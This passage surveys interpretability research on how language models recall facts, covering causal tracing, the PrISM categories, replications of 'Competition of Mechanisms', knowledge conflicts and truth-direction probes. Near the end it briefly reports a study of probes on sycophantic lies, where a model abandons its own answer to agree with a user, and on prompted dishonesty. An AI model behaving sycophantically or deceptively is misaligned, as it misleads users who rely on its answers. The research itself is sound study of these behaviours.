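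The name test separates people especially poorly. It found a cue for 175 of the 205 people it could be applied to, or 85% (the paper gives 92.5%). The 510 is therefore better read as the number of answers a cue could explain. The 478 may still include lucky guesses, because the test for guesswork needs more phrasings of each fact than this set provides.

Some prompts give away the answer whatever the subject is. One type ends in "professionally plays the sport of ice", where "hockey" is almost the only plausible next word. Adding noise to the subject raised the probability of the right answer for 22 facts, 18 of which had a cue in the prompt. For another 37, noise lowered the probability by less than 40%. Eight prompts contain the word "not", as in "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", where CounterFact counts "medicine" as correct. This happened because Meng and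 colleagues let GPT-2 XL extend the prompts before it named the object.

### Three tests and four cases

PrISM uses three tests to separate four cases. A prompt counts as generic text if the model predicts the wrong type of word, for example something other than a place when the prompt asks for a birthplace. A prediction of the right type counts as guesswork if it is among the model's top three for only one phrasing of the question. It counts as confident if it is in the top three for at least five phrasings. Confident predictions are heuristic recall if they rely on a surface cue and exact recall if they rely on a memorised fact.

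Saynova and colleagues did not sort one pool of prompts into these cases. They built each from different material:

- For generic text, they took Wikipedia sentences that begin with the subject, cut them to ten words, and dropped those where the next word began with a capital letter or a number.
- For guesswork, they used real facts from LAMA, an older collection for testing language models, about subjects with fewer than 1,000 page views.
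- For heuristic recall, they invented the subjects, mostly with a fantasy name generator, so the model could not have memorised anything about them. They kept only predictions with exactly one kind of cue.
- For exact recall, they used LAMA facts about subjects with more than 1,000 page views, and kept only correct predictions without a detected cue.

Each model has its own dataset because models differ in the facts they have learned and the cues that influence their answers. The table gives the number of prompts, with the number of distinct facts in brackets. The examples are from GPT-2 XL.

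| Case | Example | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Walker added an immense amount of material to the → book | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Sonar Kollektiv originated in → Russia | 3,282 (3,181) | 2,917 (2,846) | 2,822 (2,220) |
| Heuristic recall | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of → Japan | 8,352 (1,868) | 8,414 (1,960) | 9,224 (2,062) |
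| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of → Singapore | 1,322 (191) | 5,481 (580) | 5,995 (601) |

Of PrISM's categories, only exact recall requires the model's answer to be correct. The heuristic and guesswork examples include Sonar Kollektiv, which is from Berlin, and Hirashima Hideyoshi, who does not exist. These cases therefore show how a model produces an unsupported answer, whether or not it is right, while the suspect facts in CounterFact are ones where the unsupported answer happened to be right. The mechanism may be the same in both, but PrISM doesn't test this.

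The exact recall set for GPT-2 XL also contains about seven phrasings of each fact, so a thousand of its prompts provide much less independent evidence than a thousand facts would.

### The traces for each case

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing with the 2022 settings on 1,000 prompts per case. They counted a peak as significant only if its 95% confidence interval lay wholly above the interval for every other combination of token position and layer. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) describe the results for GPT-2 XL in an earlier version of the paper as follows:

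| Case | Where restoring clean states helped most |
|---|---|
| Generic text | Late layers at the last token, with no distinct peak in the early or middle layers |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the last token, with a smaller rise in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token |
| Heuristic recall | Late layers at the last token, and early and middle layers at the subject, all about equally |
| Exact recall | Middle MLP layers at the last subject token |

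The Llama 2 results were broadly similar, although for guesswork the middle layers at the last subject token had a slightly larger effect than the late layers at the last token.

Saynova and colleagues also repeated Geva and colleagues' attention-blocking and attribute-extraction tests. From the combined results, they conclude that late MLP layers at the last token are critical for guesswork and heuristic recall. In the 2022 account, by contrast, the late site mainly copies an answer that the model has already retrieved.

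Heuristic recall mixes two behaviours. A model may answer "Canada" to any question about citizenship (a prompt cue) or guess "Japan" from a Japanese-sounding name (a name cue). In GPT-2 XL, blocking the last token's attention to the subject clearly raised the answer's probability for prompt cues but slightly lowered it for name cues. This makes sense, because only the second kind of guess depends on the name. In the traces, the last token likewise matters more, relative to the last subject token, for prompt cues than for name cues.

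Saynova and colleagues tested how well individual traces distinguish the cases by training a small neural network to predict the case from a trace. It classified 73% of the test prompts correctly in GPT-2 XL, 78% in Llama 2 7B and 74% in Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% by chance. Of the 250 exact recall prompts in GPT-2 XL, it classified 180 correctly and 52 as heuristic recall.

A single trace is therefore only a moderately reliable sign of how the model reached its answer, and these scores may be too high. For GPT-2 XL, the 1,000 exact recall prompts needed to train and test the network came from at most 191 facts. Unless the split kept all phrasings of a fact together, the network was trained on most of the test facts in different wording.

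### What an average over mixed cases can show

The average effect over different kinds of answer can peak at a layer where no single kind peaks. In this invented example, half the answers in a test set are of one kind and half are of another. Each figure is the gain, in percentage points, from restoring one layer at the last subject token.

| Layer | Answers from a memorised fact | Answers from a name cue | Average |
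|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 15 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The patching effect peaks at layer 20 for memorised facts and at layer 10 for name cues, so someone who saw only the average would wrongly place recall at layer 15.

Saynova and colleagues tested a mixture of 330 exact recall, 340 heuristic recall and 330 guesswork prompts. The average over all 1,000 prompts largely reproduced the 2022 map, with a peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, even though two thirds of the prompts were not exact recall. They present this as a warning about mixed data, but say it doesn't prove that the 2022 result came from such a mixture.

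Exact recall can dominate the average because raw effects give more weight to facts with a large gap between the clean and corrupted runs. In another invented example, noise lowers the probability of one memorised answer by 60 percentage points and that of one guess by 2.

| Restored state | Memorised fact | Guess | Average gain | Average fraction restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle MLP layers, last subject token | 30 points (50%) | 0.2 points (10%) | 15.1 points | 30% |
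| Late MLP layers, last token | 12 points (20%) | 1.2 points (60%) | 6.6 points | 40% |

The middle layers seem more than twice as important as the late layers by the raw average, but the late layers rank higher when both answers count equally.

To give each prompt equal weight, Saynova and colleagues used the fraction restored, as Hase and colleagues had, but divided by the absolute value of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. With the absolute value, a patch that raises the probability counts as positive even when noise had already raised it. They also limited each result to between −1 and 1. Without this limit, if noise lowered a probability by only 0.001, a patch that raised it by 0.01 would score 10 and could outweigh many other prompts.

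In their mixture, normalising the effects weakened the peak at the last subject token but did not remove it. The 2022 averages used raw effects, so they may mainly describe the facts where noise lowered the probability of the correct answer the most. If so, they are a better guide to how GPT-2 XL recalls the facts it predicts most confidently than to how it reaches correct answers in general.

Normalising doesn't remove every difference in confidence, though. Saynova and colleagues ran their main traces on prompts with high-probability predictions. When they traced prompts with low-probability predictions instead, the last token had larger effects. Some of the contrast between exact recall and guesswork may therefore reflect how probable the answer was, not where it came from. It would help separate the two to compare cases within narrow bands of clean probability, as Park and Jo did with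 language models.

Selection was also stricter for heuristic prompts than for exact recall prompts, since a set of 1,000 takes only 12% of GPT-2 XL's heuristic prompts but about three quarters of its exact recall ones.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that averaging causes a similar problem for circuits, the sets of components and connections that reproduce a behaviour. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using addition problems, questions about which object is in which box, or an equal mixture of the two. They scored each circuit on a scale where 1 means it performs like the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

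| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works well for both tasks, but neither single-task circuit works for the other task, so the mixed circuit's high scores don't show that the model uses one mechanism. About 98% of the mixed circuit's connections were in at least one of the single-task circuits.

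Rai and colleagues also compared circuits for different versions of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Each circuit worked on the other version in only 43 of 136 pairs. In another 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did. Rai and colleagues did not test factual recall, but PrISM gives reason to expect the same difficulty there.

### Generic text as a control

Saynova and colleagues say in their abstract that exact recall and generic text both confirm the importance of middle MLP layers for fact recall. Generic text supports the 2022 account because it lacks the middle-layer peak seen in exact recall, and the model has no fact to recall there. The abstract's wording could suggest that both show the peak.

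If the peak had appeared, it would have seriously weakened that account, because GPT-2 XL can continue "Walker added an immense amount of material to the" with "book" without using any fact about Walker. The middle layers would then seem to process any name at the start of a sentence, and their effect on factual prompts would be weak evidence of recall.

The absence of a patching effect at the subject is limited evidence, because the two kinds of prompt differ in more than whether they require recall. In the Walker sentence, the later words largely determine the continuation, so adding noise to the name may do little to disrupt the prediction and leave little for a patch at the subject to restore.

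Heuristic recall is a closer control because it uses the same sentence templates as exact recall but with invented subjects. Restoring middle layers at the subject still helps in this case, about as much as restoring late layers at the last token. The model can't be retrieving a memorised fact about an invented person such as Hirashima Hideyoshi, so those middle layers must contribute something else, perhaps by marking the name as Japanese. Some of the effect in the 2022 traces could have the same source. The higher peak for exact recall suggests that memorised facts add to the effect, provided PrISM identified those facts correctly.

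### Page views, thresholds and relations

Page views are an indirect measure of memorisation. They count how often people looked up a subject, not how often it appeared in the training data, and they cover the subject as a whole rather than any particular fact about it. Many people may read about a musician even though few texts mention where the musician was born.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compared subjects' page views with the accuracy of Llama-3-8B's answers. The model answered 5% correctly in the least popular of three groups and 52% in the most popular. Popularity helps predict what the model knows, but nearly half of the answers about the most popular subjects were still wrong. PrISM addresses this by counting an answer as exact recall only if it is correct and consistent across phrasings.

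Low page views are a less reliable sign that a fact is missing, at least in newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it in its original Wikipedia context. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall 25% to 33% without extra reasoning before the answer.

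These frontier models stored popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. A low page-view count may therefore mean that the model has trouble retrieving a fact it has stored. PrISM could count such a fact as guesswork if the model produced it after only one phrasing. Such cases are probably less common in GPT-2 XL, which has far less capacity to store obscure facts.

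A measure taken inside the model might do better. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into simpler components, to find directions that indicate whether the model recognises an entity. Changing activations along these directions disrupts the later attention heads that normally carry the entity's attributes to the last token. Such a signal would be specific to the model, but it would indicate recognition of the entity, not recall of the particular fact.

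The cue filters also miss cases. They found no cue for 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident predictions about invented subjects. For example, the model connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. More than half of these predictions (938) were about which country or region an invented city was the capital of. The name filter does not cover that relation, although a city's name can easily suggest where it is.

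Saynova and colleagues excluded these predictions, but similar ones about real subjects could pass as exact recall if the subjects are popular and the answers correct. Two of their own exact recall examples could be guesses based on the name, since Ong is a common surname in Singapore and "Shibuya-kei" sounds Japanese even to someone who has never heard of the music.

The filters can also be too strict. If "London" is among the ten most likely continuations of "He was born in", they reject a memorised London birthplace as well as a guessed one. The exact recall set therefore probably contains too few facts with common answers.

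Saynova and colleagues chose the confidence thresholds (three predictions and five phrasings) by inspecting examples. They expect small changes to them to make little difference, because a prompt has to pass several tests. This is plausible, but easy to check by tracing the prompts again with a stricter and a looser threshold.

The seven relations are birthplace, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place of formation and capital. Six of the seven ask for a place, and all but three of the phrasings begin with the subject. The results may not extend to relations such as an athlete's sport or a person's native language, which are both in CounterFact.

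### Different traces and different mechanisms

A difference between two maps doesn't by itself show that the model uses two mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copying task, in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D and must later complete A B C with D. The study varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but each kind of circuit also worked on the other's prompts. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

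Token frequency is relevant here because PrISM's cases also range from popular subjects to names that don't exist. However, Makou and colleagues did not distinguish token positions in their circuits, and PrISM's main contrast is between two positions, the end of the subject and the end of the prompt. Makou and colleagues' result justifies testing whether components found with exact recall also work for heuristic recall, but not assuming that they do.

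True and false answers can also have the same map. Cheang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B 12,293 questions and separated its wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject. To measure this, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 other wrong answers.

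When they intervened at each layer, the associated hallucinations depended on much the same states as the correct answers, while the other wrong answers depended much less on the subject. The similarity under attention blocking follows partly from how they sorted the answers. But they also found the similarity when they corrupted the subject's or the last token's states, and they had not used either intervention for sorting.

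Their example of an associated hallucination is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model links Obama strongly with Chicago, and the same link gives a correct answer when the question is where he studied. A model could therefore answer correctly by choosing the place it associates most strongly with the subject, without retrieving the requested fact.

PrISM could count such an answer as exact recall, because Obama is popular, his name doesn't suggest Chicago, and five phrasings of one question would all get the same answer. To detect the shortcut, an experimenter would have to ask about two relations with different answers of the same type, such as the city where someone was born and the city where they studied, and keep the subject only if the model gets both right.

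## Facts against contradicting context: a replication study

A prompt can also state a falsehood about its subject, so that a model either repeats the falsehood or gives the fact it learned in training. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies which of these happens, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model that continues with "Google" has copied from the prompt, while "Apple" has to come from memory because it isn't in the prompt. In some of the paper's other prompts, the correct answer could also be copied because it is part of the subject's name, as in "Nintendo DS Lite".

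Ortu and colleagues built 10,000 prompts from CounterFact for each of two models, GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small gave the true answer in only 4% of cases and Pythia in 30%. A false answer is not necessarily a mistake here, since the word "Redefine" in the prompts arguably invites the model to go along with the falsehood.

### Two heads that suppress the false answer

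This study does not use activation patching. Its main method, logit inspection, reads scores for the two answers out of a layer or head, much as Geva and colleagues did, without changing the run. Ortu and colleagues also intervened by knocking out attention heads and by multiplying chosen attention weights by a constant.

Logit inspection showed that attention layers favour the false answer more strongly than MLP layers do. In GPT-2 small, heads L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 have a strong opposite effect. They attend mainly to the false answer and lower its score, rather than carrying the correct answer from the subject. Knocking out both heads cut the share of correct answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

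Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the heads' attention to the false answer. A head's output at the last token is a weighted sum over the tokens up to that point:

output = Σⱼ A(j) v(j)

Here A(j) is the attention weight on token j, and v(j) is the vector the head reads from it. Multiplying the weight on "Google" by 5 adds four more copies of whatever the head already reads there. If this lowers the score of "Google", "Apple" can outscore it even though the head carries no information about Apple. The weights normally add up to 1, so the intervention can also put the head in a state it would never reach by itself, such as when a weight of 0.5 becomes 2.5.

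Boosting these two heads in GPT-2 small, and three similar heads in Pythia, raised the share of correct answers to 50% in both models.

### Repeating the experiment

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found a fault in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that the model completes correctly when the prompt contains no falsehood. But GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia's for 9,137. Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the two sets and filtered them again, which left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia.

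Most of the findings held on the repaired data. In GPT-2 small, attention layers favoured the false answer by up to about 1.3 logits, compared with about 0.7 for MLP layers, and the same few heads stood out. Boosting L10H7 and L11H10 raised the share of correct answers from 4.98% to 46.15%, close to the original result.

One claim by Ortu and colleagues held only in GPT-2 small. They reported that in early layers the correct answer is strongest at the subject and the false answer is strongest at its own token, which is also where Jumle found that models read a stated fact. In Pythia, Dotsinski and colleagues found more support for the correct answer at the words that express the relation than at the subject. They point out that the original Pythia results don't support the claim either.

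### A larger model and other wordings

Dotsinski and colleagues first extended the study to Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 15% of its prompts correctly. They found one head that strongly favours the false answer, but support for the correct answer was spread over many heads. Knocking out the head favouring the false answer, or boosting the two best heads for the correct answer by a factor of 5, had only a mild effect, with correct answers reaching 22%. The number of heads can't explain the contrast with Pythia, because both models have 1,024.

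Support for the correct answer may be more spread out in Llama, or logit inspection may miss the heads that matter. About half of the final score for each answer appeared only in the last layer, which Dotsinski and colleagues could not explain. So although the study did not find specialised heads in Llama, the model may still have some.

The second extension changed the prompts. One version replaced the repeated sentence with a question, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". Another kept the repeated sentence but replaced "Redefine" with a different word or phrase. The table shows results for GPT-2 small as shares of all prompts, calculated from the published counts.

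| Prompt | Correct before boosting | Correct after boosting | Neither answer after boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", repeated sentence | 5.0% | 44.6% | 3.3% |
| "Validate", repeated sentence | 6.2% | 47.4% | 5.6% |
| "Fact Check", repeated sentence | 3.4% | 30.9% | 3.9% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 63.5% | 32.4% |

Phrasing the prompt as a question raised the share of correct answers about as much as boosting the heads did. GPT-2 small's tendency to repeat the falsehood therefore seems to depend heavily on the same sentence appearing twice in the prompt. However, Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the questions separately and added new ones, so the two sets of prompts contain different facts, and some of the increase may come from the choice of facts.

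The paper's figure for the boosted questions is 94.02% because it leaves out prompts where the model gave neither answer. Boosting removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 correct ones. The heads evidently suppress the false answer much better than they help the model recall the true one.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another reproduction, varied the sentence structure. GPT-2 small answered 412 of 10,000 prompts correctly with the original structure, 2,186 when the first sentence took the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google.", and 10 when both sentences began with "Many people know iPhone. It". Boosting the heads by a factor of 5 raised these numbers to 5,032, 7,651 and 2,990 respectively, so the direction of the effect generalises across these wordings but its size doesn't.

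### When the subject contains the answer

For the third extension, Dotsinski and colleagues used a classifier to sort the original GPT-2 prompts by topic. Two of the 26 categories, "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics", accounted for more than half of the prompts. Nearly all the prompts in these two categories are about which company makes a product, and most product names begin with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007".

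This leak undermines the evidence for recall in two ways. A high score for "Honda" at the subject may only reflect that the subject contains that word. And once an intervention has suppressed the false answer, the model can copy the correct answer from the subject without having learned who makes the product.

The results by topic fit this explanation. After boosting, correct answers outnumbered false ones only in the two product categories and in "Internet and Telecom". In "Arts and Entertainment", where prompts ask about things like a celebrity's citizenship, neither answer scored highly at the subject. Dotsinski and colleagues also tried prompts from MQuAKE, a dataset with a different mix of topics. Boosting had little effect on most of those topics, but only 228 prompts passed the filters.

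Campregher and colleagues split the prompts directly by whether the subject's name contained the answer, because topics also differ in other ways. It did in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. When they boosted the heads by a factor of 10, GPT-2 small gave the correct answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the rest. It gave neither answer to 45% of the rest. The overall figure of about 50% is therefore an average of two very different results.

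In Pythia's dataset, only 28.6% of the prompts had this leak. Without it, boosting raised the share of correct answers from about 30% to about 40%, so Pythia shows more sign of recall. Because the leak was less common in Pythia's dataset, the original comparison between the two models was partly a comparison between two kinds of prompt.

The leak is unlikely to explain the 2022 map, because Saynova and colleagues found that none of the GPT-2 XL facts they checked had an answer that repeats part of the subject.

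Reproducing a result does not show that it generalises. Dotsinski and colleagues closely reproduced the 50% figure, but their repaired dataset drew on the same prompts and had the same leak, so a successful reproduction could not have revealed the problem. Testing whether the result generalises requires changing something that should make no difference if the claim is true. Here, if the two heads helped the model recall facts, they should also help when the subject's name doesn't give the answer away.

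### What the heads do

Campregher and colleagues also made the first sentence true, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Boosting heads that favour facts should do no harm here, but boosting these heads by a factor of 10 reduced GPT-2 small's correct answers to below 70%, and Pythia's too. Pythia mostly produced "the" or "also" instead. The researchers conclude that these heads suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true. The effect is specific to these heads, since boosting random heads in the same layers by up to 10 left the model mostly repeating the first sentence when it was false.

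A third reproduction describes the heads differently. Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, call them copy regulators that penalise copying falsehoods and reward copying facts. The second part is hard to reconcile with Campregher and colleagues' test on true statements. (Maria Heuss is an author of all three reproductions, so they are not fully independent.)

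Heads can also change roles. In Pythia, Campregher and colleagues found that head L24H5 favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the correct one when it is a language. Its average effect across the dataset is only 0.03 logits, so a search for the heads with the largest average effects would miss it. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that highly influential heads often support both the remembered answer and the one stated in the context at once. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), they also found that heads can switch which answer they support when the conflict changes slightly.

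### Contradictions in the training data

A model may also learn two incompatible facts during training. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created this situation with biographies of 2,000 invented people, 1,000 of whom had a second biography with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The researchers trained four existing models further on these texts, then gave each model part of a biography ending in "University of".

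Suppose the model answers "Ohfgrgr", and an experimenter wants to patch in a state that recalls only "Ukopnwm". Finding a source prompt for that state is difficult:

- Another prompt about Cavalli may activate both memories, because the same model has learned both biographies.
- A prompt about someone who wasn't in the training data gives the model nothing to recall.
- A prompt about another graduate of Ukopnwm can recall the right university, but the state also carries information about that other person, which may affect the result.

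Pham and colleagues avoided these problems by training a second copy of each model from the same starting weights, without the contradictory biographies. They then used activation patching across the two models, running the same prompt through both and patching the clean copy's states into the conflicted model. The source and receiving runs therefore have the same wording and the same person, but only the conflicted model was trained on text about the second university.

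Pham and colleagues had also trained the clean copy on fewer biographies, 2,000 instead of 3,000. To check whether this mattered, they trained another clean copy whose extra facts were about new people. Patching from it gave nearly the same results as before in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B. The method still assumes that the two copies represent information in the same way after separate training. Patching between them for people with only one biography, where the answer should stay the same, would help test this.

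The table shows how often patching the best attention layer at the last token changed the answer from the second university or employer to the first. The last column uses DynamicQA, a dataset of real facts that includes changing and disputed ones.

| Model | Source: another person, same model | Source: same prompt, clean model | Clean model, real-world facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 23.5% | 21.4% | 14.1% |
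| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.6% | 61.9% | 42.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 64.9% | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 58.6% | 27.4% |

The clean model gives no clear advantage in success rate, although its results are easier to interpret. One likely reason is that the best layers are all in the last quarter of the model, where the last token's state may already contain the answer. The other person's state would then work just as well, because that person went to the same university. Patching a finished answer into the model also doesn't show where the two memories came into conflict.

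Pham and colleagues have separate evidence that the conflict appears late. They read predictions from each layer of GPT-2 XL and measured their entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain. Entropy fell in both copies until layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the clean copy but rose in the conflicted copy towards 1 bit, the entropy of two equally likely answers. The other three models showed a similar pattern. However, the conflicted model might have retrieved both answers earlier in a form that this method can't detect.

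Patching individual heads worked better than patching a whole attention layer. When 30 heads were chosen separately for each case, patching them from the clean model changed between 68% and 98% of the answers about invented people. Pham and colleagues then patched only the heads that ranked in the top 30 in at least half of the cases. This changed 5% of the answers in GPT-2 XL and 52% in Qwen3-4B. They take this as evidence, but not proof, against a single circuit for resolving conflicts. The comparison between models is uneven because only five heads qualified in GPT-2 XL.

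### Limits of the invented biographies

The clean copy is free of contradictions only if the original model had no information about the subject. Pham and colleagues therefore had to invent the people and use random strings for the universities and employers. With real-world facts, they could remove contradictory texts from the further training but not from the original model's training data, so the "clean" model may also have conflicting memories.

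This may be one reason why patching worked less well on DynamicQA. The scoring also differed, because Pham and colleagues checked only the first token of an invented name but the whole answer for a real-world fact. We therefore can't attribute the whole drop in the table to real conflicts being harder to resolve.

The invented contradictions are also unusually balanced. For each conflicted person, one biography supports each answer, and in GPT-2 XL the average probabilities of the two answers differed by less than 0.02 before patching. Real contradictions often involve a common claim and a rare one, or an old fact and its replacement, and a model may assign one answer a much higher probability.

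Finally, Pham and colleagues patched only attention at the last token, so their results don't show whether the MLP layers at the end of "Niels Cavalli" retrieve one university or both.

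## Judging claims and chaining facts

Most of the experiments so far had a model supply the last word of a fact. Other tasks require it to judge whether a stated fact is true, answer in another language, or use one fact to find another. The model may draw on the fact at different tokens and layers in these tasks, so patching results from sentence completion may not apply to them.

### Patching a true-or-false judgement

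Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, patched three Llama 2 models while they classified statements as true or false. Each prompt shows two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The donor prompt has "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. They copied the residual-stream state at one token and layer from the true version into the false one, and measured log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), which equals the logit difference between the two answers. The experiment is therefore a subject swap scored on the logit scale.

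In the 13-billion-parameter model, three sites had large effects.

| Patched tokens | What the state probably carries |
|---|---|
| The city's name | Which city the statement is about |
| "Canada" and the full stop after it | Something about the whole statement, perhaps whether it is true |
| The last token of the prompt | The answer (its states decode to words like "true" and "TRUE") |

The first and last of these match the two sites for sentence completion, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. As in earlier experiments, patching was bound to have some effect at the only word that differs between the prompts and at the token that produces the answer.

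Completion prompts stop before the object, so they have no counterpart to the site at the end of the statement. That site also varies with the model and the topic. It appears at the full stop in the 7B and 13B models, but in the 70B model it appears there for statements about cities and not for statements about Spanish words.

Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that these states represent the statement's truth. The patching result alone doesn't establish this, because the state at the full stop might carry only "Toronto", with later layers comparing it with "Canada". A control using a different fact would help. If a state from "The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam." also produced TRUE, it would have to encode that the statement is true. Because the experiment patched whole states, it also can't show whether judging a statement relies on the same MLP layers at the subject as completing one.

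Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They too found effects at the subject, the object and the last token. The maps of these effects for base and instruction-tuned Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. These correlations somewhat overstate the agreement, because Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. Patching states from the base models into the tuned ones almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues describe the sites as places where the models store knowledge, which patching activations cannot show.

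### Can a direction carry the verdict?

Marks and Tegmark tested their hypothesis further with linear probes, classifiers that score a state by how far it lies along one direction. The simplest direction runs from the average state of the false statements to the average state of the true ones:

truth direction = mean(true) − mean(false)

They took this direction from statements about cities and added it to the end-of-statement states of false claims about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". A direction from the cities data can't tell the model what "fruta" means, so this does much of the work of a different-fact control. With D for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), they calculated

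share of the gap closed = (D(shifted false) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

A value of 1 means the model labels the false statements as true with the same confidence as true statements. They also subtracted the direction from true statements. The table shows results for the 13B model.

| Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
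| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two city probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but one shifted the model's answers far more than the other. Accurate classification therefore doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction.

The direction in the last row came from non-factual text ending in a likely or an unlikely word, but it still changed many judgements. For the Spanish statements, truth and the probability of the text correlate at 0.95 (measured in the 70B model), so making a statement seem more probable might be enough to change the judgement. The negated versions would have been a better test, because the correlation there is −0.89. However, probes trained on likely text scored below chance on some such datasets, which suggests that the states carry more than plausibility.

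### Transfer across negation, topics and kinds of claim

If a model has one general representation of truth, a probe trained on some statements should also work on others. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks false statements above true ones.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. As a control, they trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These probes scored only 0.50 to 0.58 even on the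 topic they were trained on, so the separation between true and false statements comes from the model's training.

Some of the failures may depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements but scored about 0 on negated ones. It was probably detecting whether the city and country belong together, which makes "Paris is not in France" look true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13 for the 8B models, about where Poulis and colleagues found the model changing from the first pattern to the second.

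Probes also transferred poorly when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. In one task, the model judged whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on the two-city version scored 0.57 on this task, while a probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. The model's states therefore contained some information about the right answer, but along a different direction from the one the two-city probe had learned. Probes for one-step arithmetic did much worse on two-step and three-step sums.

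The wording of the prompt also matters. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the new probe direction was almost at right angles to the old one in many layers. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that truth directions transfer unevenly when a lie comes earlier in a conversation, and better when every prompt ends with the same phrase.

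Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well probes transfer between kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did equally poorly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that dataset, a true statement counts as the lie, so a probe that tracked factual truth should have scored near 0. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes tracked neither factual truth nor dishonesty there.

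A single probe trained on all these domains did well on every one, so poor transfer between two domains doesn't prove that a general direction is absent. But adding the general direction to the model's states slightly worsened its answers, while adding domain-specific directions improved them. The model may not use the general direction, even though a probe can read it.

The ability to judge truth may also develop separately from recall. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a one-layer toy transformer memorised individual facts within a few training steps and only much later separated true statements from false ones. A map of how such a network completes facts could therefore describe a stage of training before the network has any representation of truth.

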